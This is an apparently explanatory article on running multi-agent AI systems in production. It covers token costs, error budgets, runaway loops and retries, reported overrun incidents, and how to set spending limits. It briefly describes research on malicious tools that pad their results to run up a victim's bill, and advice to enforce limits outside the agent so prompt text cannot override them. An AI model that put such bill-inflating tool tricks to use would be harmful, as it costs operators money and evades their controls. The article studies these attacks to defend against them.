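# Spending limits, anomaly detection and rollback for multi-agent AI systems in production

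## Agent systems in production and the reliability practice they draw on

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (a system that reads text and generates more of it) chooses the next action in a loop. The action is often a tool call, such as a database query or a request to a bank's payment system. The program carries out the call, adds the result to the model's input, and calls the model again, until the model returns a final answer. In a multi-agent system, several agents pass tasks or messages to one another to finish one job. A run is one such job from its first model call to its last, including every sub-agent and tool call it triggers.

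Companies now let multi-agent AI systems act on live data without a person approving each step. Operators have to limit costs, notice when a run goes wrong, stop it and repair what it changed. Much of the practice for this comes from site reliability engineering, the discipline Google developed for running large online services. Some of that practice applies to agents unchanged, but some relies on assumptions that don't hold for language models.

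Agents have spread fastest in large firms. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people conducted in May and June 2026. Among respondents at organizations with at least $1 billion in revenue, 40 percent said their organization was scaling agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller organizations, the share stayed at 22 percent. These figures are based on how respondents described their organization's phase of adoption rather than on counts of running systems. About a fifth of all respondents said operating costs, including model usage, had constrained their use of AI.

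For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025, then narrowed the survey to 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 systems with data on step counts, 68 percent ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 percent ran fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. Only one let its agent explore freely, in a sandbox cut off from live systems. Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their own professional networks and do not present the percentages as fixed estimates of prevalence, and the data are now a year old. Still, the results suggest that most operators in 2025 kept a person close by. Agents nonetheless took several steps between human checks, which is enough to make a mistake such as paying an invoice twice.

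### One job from start to finish

In an invented but ordinary example, a company reconciles each supplier's invoices once a week. It checks every invoice against the purchase order and the delivery record, pays those that match and queries the rest. Each run handles one supplier's invoices for one week, and the run in this example has twelve.

A scheduler starts the run by sending the supplier's name and the folder of invoices to an orchestrating agent, which divides the work among sub-agents. It passes the folder to one of them, the matching agent, which has one tool for searching purchase orders and another for searching the warehouse's delivery records. The matching agent returns a list in which ten invoices agree with the records, one bills for 120 units where the warehouse received 100, and one looks like a copy of an invoice from the week before.

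The orchestrating agent sends this list to the other sub-agent, the payment agent, whose tools can write as well as read. The payment agent marks ten invoices as approved in the accounting system, schedules ten payments through the bank, and e-mails the supplier about the remaining two. The orchestrating agent then writes a summary for the accounts department, and the run ends.

Every model call in this sequence costs money, and a tool call can add a fee. Only the payment agent changes outside data, through its tools for the accounting system, the bank and the supplier's inbox.

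### What a model call costs

Providers bill model calls by the token, a unit of text that is usually a word or part of one. Anthropic's *Pricing* puts an average web page of 10 kilobytes at about 2,500 tokens, or roughly four characters to the token. Input tokens (what the model reads) and output tokens (what it generates) have different prices, and output costs several times as much:

cost of a call = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price) + tool fees

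In November 2026 Anthropic charged $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for its model Claude Opus 5.5. At those prices the invoice run might come to a dollar:

| Part of the run | Model calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost | Outside data it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrating agent | 3 | 30,000 | 3,000 | $0.18 | none |
| Matching agent | 12 | 100,000 | 10,000 | $0.60 | none |
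| Payment agent | 5 | 30,000 | 5,000 | $0.22 | invoice status, payments, e-mail |
| Whole run | 20 | 160,000 | 18,000 | $1.00 | |

The token counts are invented, and the calculation ignores the discount that providers give on text they have recently processed. It still shows that an agent's cost is a poor guide to the damage it can do. The matching agent accounts for 60 cents and cannot alter any records, while the payment agent can send money to the wrong account for 22 cents or less. A spending limit therefore gives little protection against damage, and the operator needs other controls for that.

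The choice of model changes the total considerably. OpenAI's *Pricing* listed GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 at $10 for input and $50 for output, so the same token counts would cost $2.50. On Anthropic's smallest current model, Claude Haiku 5.5, they would cost 2.5 cents if no single prompt exceeded 100,000 tokens, above which the rates rise fivefold. Token counts also vary between models, because each model family splits text into tokens differently. Anthropic's *Token counting* says that a prompt uses roughly 30 percent more tokens on its recent Fable and Mythos models than on models before Claude Opus 4.7.

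The names and descriptions of the available tools count as input, along with the user's request and the results that the tools return. Anthropic's standard set of browser tools adds about 6,600 input tokens to a request before the agent has opened a page. Some tools also carry a separate charge. Anthropic and OpenAI both charge $10 per 1,000 web searches, on top of the charge for the tokens in the search results.

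The operator learns the exact cost of a call only when the call ends. The operator can count much of the input beforehand, and Anthropic offers a free service for this. The service rejects requests that include web search or most other tools that Anthropic runs on its own servers, because the results enter the model's input during the call. For those requests, the operator gets the count with the response.

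Output is harder to predict. The model generates text until it reaches an end, and many current models also generate reasoning tokens, intermediate text that the caller never sees but pays for at the output price. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, a model may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, and the response includes the exact number. At the Astra price above, 300 reasoning tokens cost $0.015 and 30,000 cost $1.50.

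An operator can limit the output charge for a call by capping the number of tokens it may generate. But if the model reaches the cap while still reasoning, the operator pays for the input and the reasoning and may get no visible answer. OpenAI advises developers who are new to these models to leave room for at least 25,000 tokens of reasoning and output. On Astra, a call that used all 25,000 would cost $1.25 in output, more than the whole invoice run costs on Opus 5.5.

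### Service level objectives and error budgets

Money is one thing to keep within bounds, and failure is another. For failure, operators can borrow a method from Google's engineers. A service level objective is a target for how often a service must succeed over a period. Google's *Implementing SLOs* recommends measuring performance against it as a ratio, the number of good events divided by the number of all events. The error budget is whatever the objective leaves over, 100 percent minus the target. For a target S and a number of runs N:

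allowed failures = (1 − S) × N

Suppose the company sets a target of 99 percent for its invoice system and expects 10,000 runs in a quarter. The error budget is 0.01 × 10,000, or 100 failed runs. If a change to the matching agent's instructions causes 50 runs to fail in one afternoon, it uses up half the quarter's budget. In Google's own example, a 99.9 percent target over 3 million requests allows 3,000 errors, so an outage that causes 1,500 errors also uses up half the budget.

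Google argues for reliability targets below 100 percent because each further improvement costs more and benefits users less. It also argues that a service that may never fail can never change, because changes are the largest source of outages. Google's *Embracing Risk* describes how an error budget resolves the conflict between developers, who want to release new versions quickly, and the engineers responsible for reliability, who want to slow releases down. Both sides agree beforehand on how much failure to allow. While some of the budget remains, releases continue, often starting with a small share of the work (a canary release). Once failures have used it up, releases stop and the effort goes into making the system more reliable.

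The same reasoning helps in choosing the target. Raising the invoice system from 99 to 99.9 percent would avoid 90 failures in 10,000 runs. If a clerk needs half an hour at $40 an hour to fix a failed run, the improvement is worth $1,800 a quarter, and extra checks that cost more than this would lose money. This calculation assumes that all failures do about the same harm. In Google's example of an address book, failing to show profile pictures is a nuisance, but showing one user's private contacts to another may justify taking the whole service down. An invoice left unpaid until Monday and a payment to a stranger's account each count as one failure, so a company may want a separate, much stricter target for wrong payments.

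A target for whole runs also requires each step to be very reliable. The invoice run takes 20 model calls. If one wrong call spoils the run and errors are independent, each call must be right about 99.95 percent of the time for the run to reach 99 percent, or about one error in 2,000 calls. Checks that catch errors during the run lower this requirement.

Operators have to distinguish an error budget, which counts failures, from a spending limit, which is the most that a call, run, team or account may spend. A run that pays the wrong supplier 80 cents uses up part of the error budget but stays well within any sensible spending limit. A run that reconciles all twelve invoices correctly but costs $40 uses none of the error budget but exceeds a sensible spending limit. If the spending limit is hard, meaning that the system refuses any further spending, a run that reaches it halfway through its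 payments also counts as a failure because it has not finished its job.

### Where agents differ from ordinary services

Google's engineers apply error budgets to batch work as well as to websites, because most batch systems clearly define a successful unit of work. It is much harder to define what counts as success for an agent.

An ordinary service runs fixed code, so the same input follows the same path, apart from faults of timing and load. An agent given the same twelve invoices twice may look up the records in a different order, skip a lookup, or split the work differently between its sub-agents. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed named this variability in planning as one reason for limiting the number of steps. They also reported that a newer model could break a working system, so some teams kept old models in service alongside new ones. Testing therefore requires more trials.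 If an agent fails on a given input one time in a hundred, ten trials in a row will succeed about 90 percent of the time. An operator needs about 300 trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent.

A failed run may also appear successful. Google's worked example measures the reliability of a mobile game's server by the status code returned with each response, counting codes in the 500s as failures and all others as successes. Suppose that the matching agent misreads a delivery record and approves the invoice for 120 units. The payment agent schedules the payment, the bank accepts it, every tool returns a normal code, and the summary lists eleven invoices paid and one in query. Judged by its status codes, the run succeeded. The summary may not reveal the error either, because a model generated it from what the agents had passed along, and nothing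 ensures that it matches the bank account.

Google suggests measuring the correctness of data pipelines directly, either by feeding in records whose right answer the operator already knows or by recomputing a sample of results with an independent, usually more expensive method. Both methods suit the invoice job. The operator can plant test invoices, using a payment tool that cannot reach the bank, and have a clerk re-check a sample of runs. But a clerk who re-checks 200 runs will find about two failures if the true rate is 1 percent and about four if it is 2 percent, and that difference is too small to show whether the system is meeting its target. Many jobs also have no quick way to check results. Pan and colleagues found that coding agents were a rare exception because compilers and test suites give immediate feedback, while one team's insurance agents got feedback only later, through financial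 losses or delays in approving a patient's treatment.

Agents also make retries less safe. When a request to an ordinary service fails, the caller can usually send the identical request again, and a well-built service recognizes the repeat and does not carry it out twice. Suppose the payment agent loses its connection after scheduling six of the ten payments. If the operator restarts it, the model chooses its steps afresh. It may schedule only the four missing payments, or it may combine all ten invoices into one transfer. The bank would have no reason to treat that transfer as a repeat, because neither its amount nor its reference matches an earlier payment. The supplier would then be paid twice for six invoices without any component reporting an error.

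The operator of such a system has four tasks. It must limit what a run can spend, which is harder when agents hand work to one another because each hand-off leads to more model calls. It must detect runs that go wrong without reporting an error, and for this it needs a trace, the time-ordered record of what each agent did. It must be able to stop a run with a switch outside the agent, known as a circuit breaker, because a malfunctioning program can't be relied on to stop itself. Finally, it must undo what the run changed, and how far it can do so differs among the payment agent's three tools. The company can reset an invoice's status in the accounting system and cancel a scheduled payment until the bank sends it, but it cannot take back an e-mail that the supplier has read.

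## How the cost of a run grows

The cost of a run is the cost of a single call, summed over all its calls. If the run makes N calls, and call number i reads pᵢ input tokens and generates oᵢ output tokens:

cost of a run = Σ (pᵢ × input price + oᵢ × output price) + tool fees, summed over i = 1 to N

The prices can differ from call to call because agents in the same run may use different models. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses this sum, without the tool fees, to price whole sessions from the token counts that providers report.

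A run costs more when it makes more calls and when each call reads more text. In most agent systems, each call reads what the earlier calls produced, so later calls read more text. Doubling the number of calls can therefore nearly quadruple the cost of a run.

### Loops, retries and sub-agents

An agent's loop does not guarantee that the model will ever return a final answer. Suppose the warehouse has lost the delivery record for one invoice. The matching agent searches by order number and finds nothing, so it searches by supplier, then by date, then by order number again. Each search is a reasonable next step and requires another model call. The program continues until the model reports that the record is missing or the run reaches a limit someone has set.

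Retries cost little when a fault is temporary. If a tool fails one time in ten and the failures are independent, an agent that retries until it succeeds needs 1/(1 − 0.1), or about 1.11, attempts on average. If the fault is permanent, the agent never succeeds and keeps retrying.

Retries also multiply when several layers of a system each repeat failed work. Suppose the software that connects the matching agent to the warehouse tries every request three times before it reports an error. The agent calls the tool three times before it gives up, and the orchestrating agent gives the task to a fresh matching agent up to three times. One broken record then causes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests to the warehouse and at least nine model calls, although no single component makes more than three attempts.

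Sub-agents that start other sub-agents multiply calls faster still. If every agent starts b others and delegation goes d levels deep, the run contains 1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ agents. With three levels of delegation, that is 85 agents if each starts four others and 156 if each starts five. If every agent makes six calls, raising the number from four to five adds 426 calls to the run. An operator who lets agents delegate without limits leaves both b and d to the model. Two agents can also generate any number of calls without starting others, if each keeps answering the other's question with a question.

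### Growth from resent history

A model retains nothing between calls, so each new prompt has to include the agent's earlier steps for the agent to build on them. Some programs reassemble this history themselves and others leave it to the provider. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier tool results can count as billable input either way.

Let P be the number of tokens in the first prompt, with its instructions and tool descriptions, and let each tool result add T tokens. The first call reads P tokens, the second P + T, the third P + 2T, and call number n reads P + (n − 1)T. Over N calls the provider bills the first prompt N times. It bills tool results 0 + 1 + 2 + … + (N − 1) times, which comes to N(N − 1)/2:

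total input = N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T

With a first prompt of 5,000 tokens and tool results of 2,000 tokens each, a run of 50 calls reads 250,000 + 1,225 × 2,000, or 2.7 million tokens. A run of 100 calls reads 500,000 + 4,950 × 2,000, or 10.4 million. On Claude Opus 5.5, at $4 per million input tokens, the 50-call run costs $10.80 in input and the 100-call run costs $41.60. On GPT-6 Astra, at $10 per million, they cost $27 and $104. Output grows only in proportion to the number of calls. If each call generates 500 tokens, 100 calls on Opus 5.5 cost $1 in output.

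In this example, the second term, which covers the resent tool results, makes up half the total after six calls and 95 percent after 100. Shortening tool results therefore saves more on long runs than shortening the instructions.

The formula is a simplification. T should include the model's own output as well as tool results, which vary in size, because both join the history. The formula also ignores the limit that every model has on prompt length. Once the history reaches that limit, the next call fails unless the program drops or summarizes old text. If the program keeps dropping text, the cost per call stays at its maximum.

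A run can become expensive without any single call looking alarming. In the 100-call run, the first call costs 2 cents in input and the last costs 81 cents. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software risks, gives a similar example in its 2026 list for language-model applications. According to SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption*, the cost per turn in that example rises from about $0.001 to about $0.50 by turn 100, while every request stays within its own limits. The formula gives similar costs for an agent that starts from 500 tokens and reads one average web page of 2,500 tokens per turn. At $2 per million tokens, its first call costs $0.001, its hundredth just under $0.50, and the whole session about $25.

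Dividing the work among sub-agents can reduce the total, because each sub-agent starts with a short history. Suppose an orchestrating agent splits the 100 calls among ten sub-agents, each with the same 5,000-token first prompt. Each sub-agent reads 140,000 tokens over its ten calls, so together they read 1.4 million. If each returns a result of 2,000 tokens, the orchestrating agent's eleven calls add 165,000. The total is about 1.6 million tokens, compared with 10.4 million for a single agent.

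That saving depends on dividing the job into parts that don't overlap. A sub-agent without access to the others' findings may repeat their searches. If each sub-agent needs 30 calls instead of ten, the total returns to 10.4 million, and the operator pays for 311 calls to do the work of 100. So a multi-agent system may cost much less than a single agent or much more, depending on how much work the sub-agents duplicate.

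### What prompt caching changes

The discount on recently processed text applies when a prompt begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, because the provider can reuse its stored work on the matching part. Agents' prompts usually qualify, because each one repeats the previous prompt and adds new text at the end.

Suppose the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for cached input and nothing extra for storing it. The run then pays the full price once for the first prompt and once for each tool result it reads, and a tenth of the price for every repeat. On Opus 5.5, with the same P and T, the input costs would be:

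| Calls | Total input tokens | Tokens billed at full price | Input cost without caching | Input cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 140,000 | 23,000 | $0.56 | $0.14 |
| 50 | 2,700,000 | 103,000 | $10.80 | $1.45 |
| 100 | 10,400,000 | 203,000 | $41.60 | $4.89 |

Caching cuts the input cost of the 100-call run by 88 percent, but the cost still grows quadratically because the repeated input keeps accumulating, though at a lower price. Going from 50 calls to 100 multiplies the cost by 3.4 with caching and by 3.9 without it.

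The discount is also easy to lose. If a program puts the current time at the top of every prompt, the beginning never matches the cached text, and the provider charges full price for every call. Caches expire too, so if an agent waits overnight for an approval, the provider may charge full price for rereading its history. If an operator shortens old tool results to save tokens, the provider charges full price on the next call for everything after the change.

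Zhang and colleagues measured the cost of keeping the history, pricing cached and uncached input separately. They mainly study malicious tools that pad their results to run up a victim's bill, but a provider charges the same for resent text whoever wrote it. They ran tasks on two providers under three policies: keeping every tool result in full, deleting old results, and compressing them by fixed rules. Keeping everything raised the mean cost of a session by 21.2 to 35.9 percent.

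Deleting old results was a poor way to avoid this cost. After deletion, agents on each provider completed only two of twelve tasks that depended on earlier results. With compression, they completed ten on one provider and eleven on the other. Twelve tasks are too few for a reliable success rate, but the gap is large. Agents may also look up deleted results again, which adds calls.

### Overruns in public issue trackers

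In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) searched the public issue trackers of open-source agent software to find which causes of expensive runs occur in practice. Khan is an independent researcher, and he uses the resulting catalog to make the case for a software library he wrote to enforce budgets.

The catalog has 110 entries from 21 projects, dated from 2023 to April 2026. Khan classifies 63 as confirmed overruns, in which a user reported excess cost with reproducible symptoms. In another 28, a project's maintainers acknowledged that a limit was missing or broken. Fourteen are requests for a budget feature, and five are mixed cases.

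Most of the sums are small by company standards. One user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spent $235 in four days because of a loop in compaction, the step that summarizes a long history to make room for more. The largest loss Khan describes, about $2,150 from a single user, dominates the catalog's monetary total. The growth in tokens can be more striking than the bill. One project used a model to observe other agents' work, and that component read up to 2 million tokens in a single call.

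Khan sorted all 110 entries, including those that aren't confirmed overruns, into eight groups by mechanism:

| Mechanism | Entries | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Costs that the operator cannot see properly | 22 | 9 |
| Growth of the prompt | 13 | 7 |
| Growth of stored data | 13 | 5 |
| No overall budget in the software | 12 | 6 |
| Delegation to several sub-agents | 11 | 6 |
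| Settings that the software silently fails to pass on | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media that inflate the prompt | 6 | 2 |

Retry loops form the largest group, with about a quarter of the entries, but the counts are soft. A second person sorted the same entries without seeing Khan's choices, and Khan reports their agreement as Cohen's kappa. This statistic compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

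κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For the mechanism groups, kappa was 0.44, which Khan calls moderate. The two raters agreed well on poorly visible costs (0.78) and fairly well on images and other media (0.65). The other groups overlapped, understandably, because an agent that retries a failing tool also lengthens its own prompt, and an overall budget would have stopped the agent.

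Kappa was much higher, at 0.837, when the raters labeled each entry as a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a maintainer's statement or a feature request. They gave the same label 89.4 percent of the time, compared with about 35 percent expected by chance. This result supports the labels more than it supports the figure of 63. The catalog labels 82 entries as bugs, but Khan identifies the confirmed overruns by a separate editorial judgment that can't be reproduced from the labels. He also warns that the distinction between an unfixed bug and a feature request is the weakest in the scheme.

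The catalog cannot show how often agents overspend. Khan chose projects with at least 1,000 stars (GitHub's measure of popularity) that either offered a budget setting or had an issue about overspending in their tracker. He then searched those trackers for words such as "runaway" and "infinite loop." This method finds reported overruns, but the number of runs without one is unknown. The selection also weakens Khan's observation that he found no case in which anyone prevented an overrun before a user had paid for it, because users seldom file bug reports about overruns that were prevented.

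The catalog does establish that similar faults recur, since developers working independently on 21 projects ran into them over four years. To test whether his search terms had produced this result, Khan chose 20 other projects by popularity alone, collected 3,461 issues from them and read 186. He found candidate cases in 12 of the projects, and the main mechanisms appeared again. He did this second reading alone, and for many of the cases he saw only the title and first comment.

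Cognizant's *The fastest way to scale AI agents is to make their costs* (2026), a survey of managers of technology spending in the United States, Britain and India, reports that 97 percent of organizations had seen an agent session exceed its expected cost or activity. Thirty-six percent had seen one with a material effect on budget or operations. Cognizant is a consultancy that helps companies deploy AI, so it gains when clients worry about such overruns. One unexpectedly busy session is enough for a company to count toward the 97 percent. The 36 percent figure is more informative, but it still counts organizations rather than sessions, so a company with one costly session in a million runs counts the same as a company with one a week.

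### Two expensive loops

Two widely repeated incidents involve sums more than twenty times the largest loss that Khan describes. Both accounts come from companies with something to sell, and the published details are incomplete.

The startup GetOnStack described the first in 2025. Its four-agent system helped users research market data. One agent asked a second for help, the second asked the first for clarification, and neither had a rule for ending the exchange. The loop ran for 11 days before the team noticed. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) retells the story and puts the total cost at $47,000 over four weeks.

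The weekly costs in ZenML's version are $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400. They add up to $25,658, more than $21,000 below the reported total. That total is still possible for a loop of that length. A call that reads 200,000 tokens costs 80 cents at $4 per million, and one such call every 16 seconds for 11 days comes to about $47,000. But the discrepancy makes the reported total unreliable.

When GetOnStack published the story, it was developing a platform with built-in spending limits and loop detection, and was recruiting teams to test it. ZenML, which makes software for running machine-learning systems, warns its readers about this. It also argues that a problem going unnoticed for 11 days suggests a lack of basic monitoring, which existing tools could have provided. That seems right, because the second week's bill was $891, already seven times the first week's, and a weekly check of the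 provider's invoice would have revealed the increase.

In GetOnStack's other example, agents loaded entire sets of documentation with every request, so requests expected to use 1,000 tokens used 45,000. The daily cost was $1,350, but the team had projected $30. The agents were not looping and made a normal number of calls, so a limit on the number of calls would not have caught this.

The second incident happened much faster, according to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026). An accounting agent entered a loop and made more than 15,000 high-cost API calls (requests to other software services) in less than an hour. It generated about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted business transactions in progress. No attacker was involved. The case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026) by Mandiant, a Google company that sells security testing and help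 after breaches. Mandiant therefore sees many such cases, but it also profits from concern about them. The company that ran the agent is unnamed, so outsiders cannot check the figures.

Either many calls probably ran at the same time, or much of the bill came from other paid cloud services that the agent used. Fifteen thousand calls in an hour is more than four a second, and $50,000 divided among them is about $3.33 each. At $10 per million input tokens, $3.33 pays for a prompt of 333,000 tokens. An agent making one call at a time would have to finish each in about a quarter of a second, and a model cannot read that much and respond so quickly. The difference matters to an operator because a limit on model tokens would miss charges from a database or a data-processing service.

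In a later account, *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, Churchill (2026) adds a cause. He writes that the agent worked for a global financial-services provider and could read and change its billing databases. In his version, the agent found a corrupted empty value in a record, the tool it used to format the record failed, and the agent kept trying to correct it. Churchill writes for Workloft, which runs its own fleet of agents and promotes its methods for controlling them. He attributes these details to Mandiant's report and to Help Net Security, but the Help Net Security article contains none of them. If these details are accurate, the agent was retrying a permanent fault, and its write access to the databases would explain how a formatting error disrupted live transactions.

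## Choosing spending limits

An operator can limit the cost of a single call or run, the daily spending of a user or agent, and the monthly spending of a team. Overspending that is obvious at one level can look normal at another, so most operators need several limits at once.

### What each level catches

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends layered spending limits to customers who build agents. Its *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* calls for limits per cycle, per task (roughly a run) and per day. AWS expects the per-cycle limit to catch an individual runaway loop, the per-task limit to catch the total work behind one request, and the per-day limit to catch sustained high use. Monthly team limits come from ordinary company budgeting.

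| Limit on | Overspending it catches | Overspending it misses |
|---|---|---|
| One call | A huge prompt or a very long stretch of reasoning | A loop of many cheap calls |
| One run | Loops, repeated retries and chains of sub-agents within one job | Too many ordinary runs |
| One user or agent per day | A scheduler that keeps starting the same job, or a change that makes every run dearer | A small increase that lasts for weeks |
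| One team per month | Costs that creep up across many days and agents | A large loss in one afternoon |

If a cycle means one pass through the agent's loop, a per-cycle limit will stop many loops too late. In the earlier 100-call run on Opus 5.5, a limit of 50 cents per call would allow 61 calls, with a total input cost of $15.86, before blocking the next. AWS addresses this with an automatic cutoff that tracks the number of cycles and the total token cost of the whole session.

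Run limits have a similar gap. GetOnStack's agents spent $1,350 a day on oversized prompts. If that spending was steady, a $100 daily limit would have stopped them in under two hours.

AWS also recommends a separate cap on tool calls, which can add fees as well as tokens. Another rule is to summarize the agent's history when it approaches the model's maximum prompt length.

AWS recommends checking spending against the limit before each call, because an alert sent afterward comes too late to prevent the spending. It also advises operators to enforce limits outside the agent's own loop, so that text in the prompt cannot cause the agent to ignore them. AWS sells the products it names, but operators can follow this advice with other software. When several agents spend at the same time, the check also needs a shared record of the remaining budget.

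A system can slow its work before it reaches a hard limit. AWS distinguishes cutoffs, which stop a single runaway session, from throttling, which slows all work as a daily budget runs down. For example, once the invoice system has spent 80 percent of its daily limit, the operator could start new runs at half the usual rate. On a busy day with no faults, the system would then finish late instead of stopping at the limit and leaving suppliers unpaid.

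### Setting a run limit from past costs

A lower limit reduces how much a runaway run can spend but interrupts more healthy runs. An operator with a record of past costs can estimate the cost of both the overspending and the interruptions.

Suppose a large company runs its invoice system 10,000 times a day. The numbers in this example are invented. The 99th percentile of normal run costs is $1.50, so 100 normal runs a day cost more than that. The 99.9th percentile is $4, so ten normal runs a day cost more than $4. Another five runs a day are runaways that would continue until something stopped them. Someone spends three minutes reviewing each interrupted run and deciding what to do, which costs $2 at $40 an hour.

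daily cost of a limit = (normal runs interrupted × staff cost) + (runaway runs × limit)

| Limit per run | Normal runs interrupted | Staff time | Spending by runaway runs | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | 100 | $200 | $7.50 | up to $207.50 |
| $4 | 10 | $20 | $20 | up to $40 |

The totals are upper bounds because interrupting a run may save the money it would have spent beyond the limit. They exclude staff time for the five runaway runs, which is the same in both cases.

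The $4 limit is much cheaper, although it lets each runaway run spend more than twice as much. The $1.50 limit may be no better than having none. If each runaway run ended by itself after 100 calls, having spent $41.60 on input, the five runs would cost $208 a day without any limit.

Raising the limit further soon costs more than it saves. With five runaway runs a day, each extra dollar on the limit costs up to $5 a day, so it must prevent at least 2.5 interruptions of normal runs to be worthwhile. With a limit above $8, the runaway runs alone would cost more than the $40 total at the $4 limit.

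The $4 limit is cheaper than the $1.50 limit even if the estimates are somewhat wrong. The $1.50 limit would become cheaper only if there were more than 72 runaway runs a day or if an interruption cost less than 14 cents. Interruptions are more likely to cost more than $2. If a run stops halfway through its payments and a clerk needs half an hour to sort it out, the interruption costs $20. At $20 per interruption, the $1.50 limit costs $2,007.50 a day and the $4 limit costs $220.

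Interruptions also count against the error budget. At the earlier target of 99 percent, a $1.50 limit would interrupt 100 healthy runs and use up the whole day's allowance for failures, while a $4 limit would interrupt ten and use a tenth of it.

Past costs can mislead an operator who is choosing a limit. Only ten runs in a day's data lie above the 99.9th percentile, so the operator should combine several weeks of data before relying on that figure. The operator should also separate different kinds of job. A run for a supplier with 200 invoices will cost more than a run for one with twelve, and a single limit will be too tight for the first or too loose for the second. If a hard limit already stops every run at $1.50, the record will contain no higher costs, and the operator can't tell how many runs would have finished at $1.60. A trial period with a soft limit, which raises an alert but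 lets the run continue, would supply the missing costs.

Price changes also affect how much an agent can do before it reaches a spending limit. Ramp, a corporate card issuer, tracks what its business customers pay for AI. Its *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* puts the average price of a million tokens at $1.15 in March 2026 and $0.68 some months later. At those averages, a $4 limit would have stopped a run after about 3.5 million tokens in March and about 5.9 million at the later price. The operator would lose no more money, but a runaway agent with access to live data would have longer to do damage. Operators can also cap the number of calls, because that cap doesn't depend on prices.

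When limits are set in tokens instead of money, a limit based on one model can be wrong for another. In IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills*, Eric Syphard of the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton points out that a cheaper model may use many more tokens if it has to repeat a task to get it right.

Even a well-chosen run limit only loosely constrains daily spending. With a limit of $4 per run, 10,000 runs can cost $40,000 a day without any run exceeding the limit. If the average run costs $1, a normal day costs $10,000. If a faulty update then makes the matching agent read every delivery record several times, raising the average to $3, the day costs $30,000 even though most runs stay under $4.

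A daily limit of $15,000 would stop the system after 5,000 of these runs. It would also leave the other 5,000 suppliers' invoices waiting, so it is worth adding an alert at $12,000, which would come 1,000 runs sooner.

A daily limit of $15,000 still allows almost $450,000 of spending in 30 days, compared with a normal $300,000. If costs settled at $12,500 a day, they would never reach the daily limit, but they would reach a monthly limit of $350,000 on day 28.

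### Limits that rise with progress

A fixed limit applies at the same amount of spending whether a run has reconciled eleven invoices or is still searching for one missing record. Zhang and colleagues tested a limit that takes progress into account. With this limit, the host, the program that runs the agent and sends its prompts to the provider, allows more spending only after verifying that part of the work is complete.

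This limit belongs to a set of four rules that the host applies before each model call. Zhang and colleagues gave each rule a strict, a moderate and a relaxed setting. The moderate setting stops a session under these conditions:

| Rule | The host stops the session when |
|---|---|
| Prompt size | one prompt exceeds 20,000 tokens, or the session exceeds 50,000 |
| Prompt growth | a prompt is more than 10,000 tokens longer than the last one, or more than 2,000 tokens longer if the increase is also over three times the length of the first prompt |
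| Tool use | the agent exceeds five turns of tool use in a row, three tool calls in one turn or 15 in total |
| Spending | the total cost exceeds $0.10 |

Together, the rules stopped every recurring attack in replays of recorded sessions with malicious tools. But the fixed rule for tool use also interrupted all 60 legitimate test jobs, which had eight to twelve steps, at the sixth turn. After Zhang and colleagues made the rule depend on how quickly the prompt was growing, it interrupted none of these jobs, though the fixed spending limit still stopped seven.

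One experiment tested the spending rule with the other three rules switched off. It compared two policies on 24 workflows in six categories. One policy fixed the limit at $0.10. The other started at $0.10 and raised the limit to $0.13 after seven of the workflow's ten milestones and to $0.16 after all ten. Each workflow ran twice on one model, Mistral Small 4, and the policies alternated in going first. The host checked the milestones itself and ignored progress reports from the model or its tools. A run succeeded only if it reached every milestone and gave exactly the expected answer.

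| | Fixed limit | Limit that rises with progress |
|---|---|---|
| Successful workflows | 13 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Stopped by the limit before completion | 9 | 0 |
| Mean cost per run | $0.099 | $0.113 |
| Total cost divided by successes | $0.18 | $0.12 |

The rising limit cost about 14 percent more per run but a third less per success, because the money spent on nine unfinished workflows was wasted under the fixed limit. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Nine workflows succeeded under the rising limit but failed under the fixed one, and none did the reverse. If the policies were equally good, the probability of such a one-sided result would be 2 × (1/2)⁹, or about 0.004.

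It is less clear whether linking the limit to progress made the difference, because the rising limit allowed up to $0.16 and Zhang and colleagues did not test a fixed limit that high. The fixed limit they tested was below $0.114, the median cost of a run under the rising limit. An operator who chose a limit from past costs would not set it that low. With a fixed limit of $0.16, agents might have completed just as many workflows, but a stuck agent could also have spent the full amount.

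The order of the runs also affected the results. With the fixed limit, four of twelve workflows succeeded when it was tested first and nine of twelve when it was tested second. Zhang and colleagues link this difference to prompt caching, which can help the second run. With the rising limit, eleven of twelve succeeded in either position, so it led by only two workflows when the fixed limit was tested second, with a warm cache.

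A smaller test with another provider's model supports the same conclusion. Nine of twelve workflows finished without an interruption under the rising limit. When Zhang and colleagues replayed the recorded actions against a fixed $0.10 limit, seven would have finished. Neither test shows how the method performs on other models or on jobs that cost dollars rather than cents. Zhang and colleagues have not released the code or data needed to repeat the tests.

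The method suits work that the host can check without asking a model. In the invoice run, the host could release another 10 cents each time it confirms an invoice's match in the accounting system. An agent stuck on a missing delivery record would get no more money. For a job such as market research, the operator would have trouble defining a milestone that a program can verify.

### Company limits in 2026

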